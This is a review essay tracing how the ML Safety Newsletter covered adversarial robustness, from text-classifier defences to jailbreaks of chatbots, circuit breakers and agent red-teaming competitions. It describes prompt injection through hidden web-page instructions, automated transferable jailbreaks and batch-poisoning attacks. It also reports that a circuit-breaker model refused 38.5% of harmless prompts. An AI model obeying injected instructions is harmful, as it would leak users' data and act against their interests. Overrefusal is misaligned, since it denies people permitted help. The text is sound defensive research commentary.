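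A robustness guarantee for text needs a definition of a small change. The SAFER method takes a vote over versions of a sentence with random synonyms, so its guarantee covers only synonym swaps. Wang, Bao and colleagues objected in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) that certified methods for text assume a strongly restricted attacker and are hard to apply to large networks. Guarantees are even harder to give for chatbots, because they write free text, which does not lend itself to a simple majority vote, and because a jailbreak can be any text.

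### Three defences for text classifiers

Attacks on text classifiers involve misspelling words, swapping them for near-synonyms or adding sentences. TextFooler, a common attack program, finds the words that most affect the model's output and replaces them one at a time until the label changes. The newsletter covered three defences, none of which guarantees robustness. The table gives accuracy under attack, in percent.

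| Defence | Task | Attack | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationales (issue 4) | Beer reviews | Added sentence | 59.5 | 89.7 |
| Rationales (issue 4) | Hotel reviews | Added sentence | 79.3 | 51.3 |
| Detection and rewording (issue 7) | Film reviews | TextFooler | 36.2 | 72.3 |
| Prompt templates (issue 9) | Film reviews | TextFooler | 40.2 | 46.9 |
| Prompt templates (issue 9) | Yes/no questions | TextFooler | 28.2 | 42.9 |

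Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested models that work in two stages. The first stage selects a rationale, which is an extract of words or sentences from the input, and the second uses only that extract to decide the answer. If the first stage leaves out a sentence that an attacker added, that sentence can do little harm. In one test, they added sentences such as "The tea looks horrible" to favourable beer reviews.

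On four of five tasks, the two-stage models generally lost less accuracy than a model that read everything. The exception was hotel reviews, where one two-stage model selected the words "clean" and "dirty" 98.5% of the time, even in a sentence about a car. On SQuAD, a set of reading questions, the same kind of two-stage model lost less than the ordinary model but still ended with a lower score. It fell from 77.1 to 56.5, while the ordinary model fell from 87.2 to 59.1.

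Issue 4 reported the improvement but not the exception. It also described the attacks as "token-level and sentence-level", but in the paper those terms refer to the rationales. Chen and colleagues chose attacks that don't depend on how a particular model works, and they expected stronger attacks to break all the models.

The defence in issue 7 of the ML Safety Newsletter relies on attacked text often reading oddly. The attack program TextFooler, for example, turned a film's "blend of comedy and romance" into "mixtures of mockery and ballad". Wang and colleagues trained a detector to recognise such text. When another attack program, BertAttack, also had to get past the detector, its success rate on film reviews fell from 87.3% to 11.7%. The full defence replaces a quarter of the words in any flagged text with random synonyms, then classifies the result. Accuracy on normal reviews hardly changed.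 Against an attack adapted to the random rewording, accuracy was 65.8% instead of 72.3%.

The newsletter also recommended translating text into another language and back. This raised accuracy on finished TextFooler attacks from 36.2% to 76.6%. But when the attacker could query the defended system while building the attack, accuracy was 36.0%, no better than with no defence. Wang and colleagues explained that the translator is another neural network, which the attacker can also fool. The newsletter's summary left out this failure and said that the method inserts random adjectives, when the paper used adverbs.

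Issue 9 of the ML Safety Newsletter covered a different way to turn a language model into a classifier. Developers usually add layers with random starting values and train the whole network on labelled examples. In *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023) instead kept the model's original task of filling in missing words. For a film review, they added "This movie is" followed by a blank, and trained the model to prefer words such as "great" if the review was positive.

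This raised accuracy under attack by an average of 8 points over the usual method and 3.5 points over the best defences that used adversarial training. Adding a simple form of adversarial training raised accuracy on the yes/no questions further, to 52.2%. Raman and colleagues traced much of the usual method's weakness to the random new layers and the switch to an unfamiliar task. The choice of answer words hardly mattered, and even "jack" and "jill" worked about as well. The scores may understate the benefit, because people were also 11% less accurate on the attacked texts, which suggests that some attacks changed the meaning.

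The film reviews in the table come from the same collection. Detection and rewording gained far more on these reviews than templates did, although the two teams defended different language models. But the detector has to train on examples of attacks, while a template needs none. Wang and colleagues partly answered this concern by testing the detector on three unfamiliar attack programs, and it still caught most of their output.

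### Attacks on models that adapt

One remedy for distribution shift is to let a model adjust to the data it receives in use. Issue 8 of the ML Safety Newsletter warned that this creates "yet another attack surface". *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) studied image classifiers that process pictures in batches of 200. These classifiers rescale their internal values using an average and a measure of spread, which normally stay fixed after training, but an adapting model recalculates them from each batch. This helps if, say, every picture is foggy, but it also makes each picture's label depend on the others in the batch.

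An attacker who submits some of the pictures in a batch can therefore change the label the model gives someone else's picture without altering that picture. On ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted pictures, Wu and colleagues needed only 10 attacker-made pictures per batch to give a chosen picture a chosen wrong label in at least 92.8% of trials, whichever of six adaptation methods the model used. In another test, 20 attacker-made pictures raised the error rate on the rest of the batch from 48% to 79%.

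Issue 8 correctly reported that adversarially trained models resist these attacks better. Adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate by about 80% when the attacker used eight malicious images, but with 32 the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Giving weight to the fixed values from training helped further, though Wu and colleagues acknowledged not fully solving the problem.

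Their attacker knows the model's parameters and can see every other picture in the batch, as a malicious insider might. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) calls it overly optimistic to assume access to the current parameters, since they keep changing, and proposes a more realistic test. The risk to a system in public use is probably lower than these success rates suggest.

### Superposition as a possible cause

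Issue 7's monitoring section also included a possible explanation of why adversarial examples exist. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies how small networks store information. Because few features occur together, a network can represent more features, such as a dog's snout or a car's bonnet, than it has neurons by letting their internal representations overlap. This is called superposition.

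The overlaps normally cause little interference, but an attacker can make their effects add up. Suppose a feature overlaps with m others by small amounts c₁ to cₘ, and the attacker changes the activation of each of the others by δᵢ. The false signal is the sum of the products δᵢcᵢ. Each product is tiny, but the attacker can choose the changes so that all the products have the same sign. In the toy networks, vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed.

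The newsletter pointed out that this would explain why making a network more robust worsens its performance, since a network with less interference must learn fewer features. It would also explain why wider networks do better in adversarial training, although the newsletter offered another explanation, that wider networks have room for back-up feature detectors. Elhage and colleagues were "hesitant to speculate" about how far superposition accounts for adversarial examples in practice.

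Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended this idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. In toy networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 units, more superposition generally made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They found signs that adversarial training also reduces superposition in ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier. They measured superposition there indirectly, by how well a second network could reconstruct ResNet18's internal values from a few features at a time, and the reconstructions were better for the more robust versions. Nobody had a way to alter superposition directly in a real network, so they could not test whether it causes the vulnerability there.

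### Prompt injection in issue 9

In spring 2023, issue 9 described a catalogue of threats to language models that search the web, run code or control other programs. The threats included prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions on a public web page for a model to retrieve, and the theft of users' private data through side channels. The newsletter listed the entry under systemic safety, near an item on Microsoft's cyberdefence tool, though it could also have gone under robustness, since a page with hidden instructions is an input meant to mislead a model. The newsletter urged companies to take great care before letting language models read from and write to outside services that they cannot trust.

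## Jailbreaks of chatbots and the search for defences, 2023 to 2024

Issue 10 of the ML Safety Newsletter, which the Center for AI Safety published in September 2023, was the first since issue 3 to open with robustness. Chatbots had reached the public by then, and users were writing jailbreaks by hand, which took some ingenuity and produced unreliable results. The issue's lead paper showed that a program could write jailbreaks instead.

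### Automatic jailbreaks

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and co-workers generated jailbreaks using an open model, whose parameters anyone can download. Many of these jailbreaks transferred to commercial chatbots, meaning that they also worked on models they were not built on. According to the Center for AI Safety, the jailbreaks succeeded against Google's PaLM-2 in 66% of cases, OpenAI's GPT-4 in 47% and Anthropic's Claude 2 in 2.1%. Because attacks can transfer, a company cannot protect a chatbot just by keeping its parameters secret.

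The low figure for Claude 2 does not show that it was robust in general. A second automated method, by Shah and colleagues, got harmful answers from Claude 2 in 61% of cases and from GPT-4 in 42.5% (cited in O'Gara, 2023, *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse*).

The newsletter appears to be wrong in saying that the researchers developed the attacks on Llama 2, Meta's open model. The paper's abstract names Vicuna, a chatbot made from an earlier Llama model. Vicuna's makers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so it may share weaknesses with OpenAI's models. That cannot fully explain the attacks' success, though, since the highest of the three success rates was against a Google model.

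The newsletter introduced the work only as "a new paper". It did not mention that Zou, the lead author, was affiliated with CAIS.

### The lesson from computer vision

The Center for AI Safety concluded that language model developers would now have to deal with adversarial attacks, as computer vision developers had for a decade. Researchers had published several thousand papers on the subject in that time, but simple attacks still often fooled the most robust image classifiers. O'Gara noted that the best models failed on about three in ten of the small images in CIFAR-10 under a limited attack.

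The newsletter also advised caution about the first defences against Zou's attack, which were already appearing. Researchers want to show that their defence is strong, so they have an incentive to attack it weakly. O'Gara's examples from computer vision give this some support. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading conference. Seven relied on making gradients less useful to an attacker, and the team broke six of those completely and one partly. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues got past thirteen more.

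But the designers of those thirteen defences had tried to break them with adapted attacks, so weak incentives cannot be the only cause. Attacking a new defence well is difficult even for people who try. Some designers also report their failures. For example, the team behind the detection and rewording defence in issue 7 published the test in which its translation method gave no protection.

Nicholas Carlini, who broke many published defences, warned alignment researchers that it is relatively easy to make a model look aligned. Carlini's talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, offered the history of that field as a cautionary tale.

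### Attacks that nobody prepared for

The second entry in issue 10 of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter returned to images. An attacker has more freedom to alter an image than a sentence, so images may be harder to defend. Image attacks also matter for AI agents that operate a computer using screenshots, because a web page's background could be designed to mislead the agent.

The 2021 research agenda had included a call for more work on unforeseen adversaries. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, which Hendrycks co-wrote, introduced eighteen new attacks and used them to build a test called ImageNet-UA. The newsletter compared unforeseen attacks to zero-day attacks in computer security, which exploit flaws that defenders do not yet know about.

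ResNet-50, the standard convolutional network from issue 3, scored 1%. ConvNeXt-V2-huge, a much larger and newer convolutional network, scored 19.1%. The best model, DINOv2, scored 27.7% without adversarial training. Its developers had trained it without labels on a large and varied collection of pictures. Adversarial training helped more with an ℓ₂ budget than with an ℓ∞ budget, but, according to the newsletter, existing techniques brought only small improvements.

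These scores partly support the view that models become robust as they become more capable. They do not show that size is the cause, because the models also differ in design and training. DINOv2's score suggests that varied data matters, as did the finding about CLIP in issue 4. But even the best model failed on nearly three quarters of the attacked pictures.

### The argument from misuse

Several earlier issues had connected robustness with proxies, which a main system might learn to exploit. Issue 10 named a different danger, that people could use jailbroken models to help make biological weapons. O'Gara developed this argument on the Alignment Forum on 11 December 2023. It has four steps:

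1. AI could help someone cause a catastrophe, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons.
2. Developers train models to refuse such help, but attacks can still get past that training.
3. The record of the past decade suggests that the problem has no easy solution.
4. Progress is possible, especially if researchers study language models under realistic conditions.

O'Gara accepted that the models of 2023 lacked key information about biological weapons and that they might be no more useful to a terrorist than a textbook or a search engine. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the US Congress that this could change within two to three years.

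For the third step, O'Gara cited a project by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Its researchers had used adversarial training to try to build a text filter that never let through a description of someone being injured. After they published the work, a team member took about 40 minutes to find a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The filter gave the passage a 0.10% chance of describing an injury.

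O'Gara saw grounds for hope in the differences between chatbots and image classifiers. Text consists of discrete symbols, which might give an attacker fewer options than pixel values do. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can watch for suspicious activity and ban users. Defences that stop only unskilled attackers are also useful, because most people cannot invent a new attack.

The argument, as O'Gara stated, assumes that closed models will be more dangerous than open ones and that malicious people will be able to query them. Refusal training does little to prevent misuse of an open model, since anyone with the parameters can retrain it.

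Misuse can also harm a chatbot's own users. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), from FAR.AI, warned that an attacker might trick an assistant with access to email accounts and shared files into revealing private data or taking malicious actions.

The most detailed reply agreed with nearly all of O'Gara's claims but disputed how much depended on robustness. It grew into Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. The reply assumed that a group of non-experts would need hundreds or thousands of answers from a model to make a biological weapon, much as they would need many hours of an expert's time. A company could then take these precautions:

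- Remove sensitive biology from the training data of its general model, and check that the model knows little about the subject.
- Offer a separate biology model to customers who prove their identity, for instance with a passport. This makes it hard to hold several accounts and easier to prosecute offenders.
- Charge much more for the biology model, perhaps five times as much, so that customers use it only when they have to.

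An occasional jailbreak would matter less under these conditions. The reply called this approach "considerably easier" than very high robustness, though not trivial. Its weak point is that an attacker might need only one to thirty very good answers, which would leave a company little time to notice them. The reply acknowledged this possibility but said such limited use probably would not help a terrorist much. Redwood Research also said the approach does nothing about open models.

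Later experiments supported the first precaution. In issue 16, the Center for AI Safety described work by O'Brien and colleagues and by Anthropic, who filtered dangerous material out of training data. O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter model kept its general performance and was much harder to retrain for harmful purposes. But filtering did not help when an attacker supplied the missing information while using the model. The models tested were also small by 2025 standards.

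### CAIS's defensive work in 2024

It is unclear whether any issue of the ML Safety Newsletter appeared in 2024. Reletter's directory dates issue 14 to about mid-2025, so issues 11 to 13 came out in the roughly 21 months after issue 10. Dan Hendrycks had posted earlier issues on his forum page, under the name Dan H, but the page shows none of those three, although it has regular issues of the AI Safety Newsletter up to March 2025. The Center for AI Safety covered its main robustness result of 2024 in that non-technical newsletter, in the issue *Supreme Court Decision Could Limit Federal Ability to Regulate AI*.

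CAIS also released HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests and attacks for testing models. Until then, researchers had mostly chosen their own tests, which made it hard to compare results or notice weak testing. In its review of the year, the Center for AI Safety (2024) reported that the US and UK AI Safety Institutes had relied on HarmBench when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

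HarmBench came with a form of adversarial training for language models. CAIS wrote in its review that this method "outperformed prior defenses". Hendrycks and other CAIS researchers were more critical of it in their next paper, which introduced an alternative.

### Circuit breakers

Adversarial training teaches a model to resist particular attacks, so a new kind of attack may still succeed. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) focused on the harmful answer instead. Many different inputs can lead to the same dangerous instructions, but to write those instructions the model has to form certain internal representations, which are patterns of numbers inside the network. If training disrupts those patterns, it should not matter which attack produced them. A chatbot also produces its answer in many steps, and an attacker has to stay in control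 at each one.

The method uses two sets of text. The "circuit breaker set" contains harmful answers, and the "retain set" contains ordinary conversations and other text that the model should handle as before. Let r₀(x) be the original model's representation of a text x, and r(x) that of the model in training. At step t of T, training minimises

α(1 − t/2T) · max(0, cos(r₀(x₁), r(x₁))) + α(t/2T) · ‖r₀(x₂) − r(x₂)‖₂

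Here x₁ comes from the circuit breaker set, x₂ comes from the retain set, and α is a constant. The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term pushes the representation of a harmful answer away from its original direction until it is at right angles to it, so the model can no longer continue the answer coherently. The second term keeps all other representations close to the original. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both.

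Models that already refuse harmful requests were difficult to train this way, because they rarely form the representations that the training has to change. Zou and colleagues solved this by leaving out the harmful requests and training on the harmful answers alone. They also added refusals to the retain set so the model would keep refusing.

They tested the method on two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, using HarmBench. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each version complied with. "Zou's attack" is the one from issue 10, and "AI-written" is PAIR, in which a second language model writes and revises the jailbreaks. The average covers nine attacks and plain requests. MT-Bench scores general ability out of 10.

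| Model | MT-Bench | Plain request | Zou's attack | AI-written | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, refusal training | 7.60 | 57.8 | 88.7 | 69.5 | 76.7 |
| Mistral, adversarial training | 6.00 | 16.5 | 7.8 | 59.9 | 31.7 |
| Mistral, circuit breakers | 7.53 | 4.9 | 11.2 | 23.3 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3, refusal training | 8.05 | 12.4 | 44.5 | 18.7 | 38.1 |
| Llama 3, circuit breakers | 8.00 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
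| Cygnet | 8.21 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Training a model against one attack can leave it vulnerable to others. The adversarially trained model had been trained against Zou's attack and resisted it better than the model with circuit breakers did, but most of the AI-written jailbreaks still worked on it. It also lost a good deal of general ability. The model with circuit breakers did better on average, and its MT-Bench score barely fell.

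Cygnet is a version of Llama 3 that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling representations. Only one of the nine attacks ever succeeded against it, in 7.9% of cases, and that attack assumes more access than a real attacker would have. Zou and colleagues described Cygnet's improvement as roughly a hundredfold, but the averages in the table show about a fiftyfold reduction in attack success.

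The method also protected a model that accepts images, even against projected gradient descent, although Zou and colleagues noted that robust image recognition itself was still an open problem. It also considerably reduced how often AI agents took harmful actions under attack.

Two of the authors, Hendrycks and Zou, were affiliated with both CAIS and Gray Swan AI, a company that worked on the method. The authors also chose the method's settings using sample attacks from HarmBench, the source of the final tests. Independent testing was therefore especially important.

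### Hendrycks's forecast and later challenges

The results changed Hendrycks's expectations. Shortly before the paper came out, he wrote on the forum (as "Dan H") that robustness now looked "much more tractable" for language models, though progress in vision was still extraordinarily slow. After its release, he added that this was affecting his priorities "quite a bit".

A forum critic gave an 80% chance that someone would find a good jailbreak for the released model within three months. Hendrycks, who had not claimed that the problem was solved, replied that even a 20% chance of lasting that long would imply "the most amazing advance in robustness ever", and that holding out for more than a day would be a tremendous advance. His own team had taken about a week to find a jailbreak by hand, which was a good result for a defence in a field where most fail quickly.

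The same critic expected that a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal representations, would work as well as circuit breakers. Hendrycks conceded that the team had not got round to trying one. The critic later compared the two and found that circuit breakers did better, but still thought that a probe developed with equal effort would match them.

Outside tests in July 2024, reported in *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, found more serious problems. The model with circuit breakers refused 38.5% of a large set of harmless prompts, up from 4% before they were added, a substantial loss of usefulness that MT-Bench had not detected. It was also highly vulnerable to one kind of attack missing from the original tests, which fits issue 10's warning about researchers who test their own defences.

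The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) emphasised a different result, that it took 20,000 attempts to jailbreak a model with circuit breakers in a public competition with tens of thousands of dollars in prizes. Needing that many attempts would deter most people and give a company that monitors its users plenty of warning. But an attacker with a copy of the model can make as many attempts as they like unobserved, and can share any jailbreak they find.

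CAIS also developed safeguards for open models, designed to survive an attacker's attempts to retrain the model. Neither refusal training nor Redwood Research's precautions could provide this protection.

In October, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave still considered jailbreaks "far from a solved problem". In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (2024), he described a demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger in which hidden instructions on a web page made ChatGPT send out a user's password.

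### Safeguards since 2025

When the newsletter resumed regular publication in 2025, much of its robustness coverage was about AI agents. According to Reletter's listing, issue 14 opened with CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system for preventing prompt injection, and issue 15 opened with a test of harm by agents that operate computers.

Issue 16, from about October 2025, reported the largest test of agents. Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute had held a public competition early that year, in which thousands of people tried to make AI agents pursue 44 malicious goals. The organisers selected the 4,700 most broadly effective attacks from 1.8 million attempts. The Center for AI Safety reported that an attacker using one of these attacks per goal could elicit 20% to 70% of the harmful behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attacks per goal, most models carried out nearly all of the behaviours.

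The organisers kept only the most effective attacks, so these rates are much higher than an average attempt would achieve. But a serious attacker would also choose attacks known to work. The competition shows why outside testing is necessary, since members of the public found thousands of successful attacks on models that developers had trained to refuse harmful requests.

Vulnerability was also largely independent of a model's size, and the newsletter concluded that further scaling was unlikely to fix it. This result is less hopeful than the one from ImageNet-UA, where larger and better-trained classifiers made some progress. The two tests differ in many ways, but the agents are closer than the classifiers to the systems companies now sell.

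Some newer defences add separate safeguards around the model. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, are filters trained on artificial examples that follow a set of written rules. In January 2025, *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a blog that selects safety papers, chose them as its paper of the month and called them a promising defence against universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. Safeguards still vary in quality between developers. When FAR.AI compared them in July 2026, they held on two of the four models.
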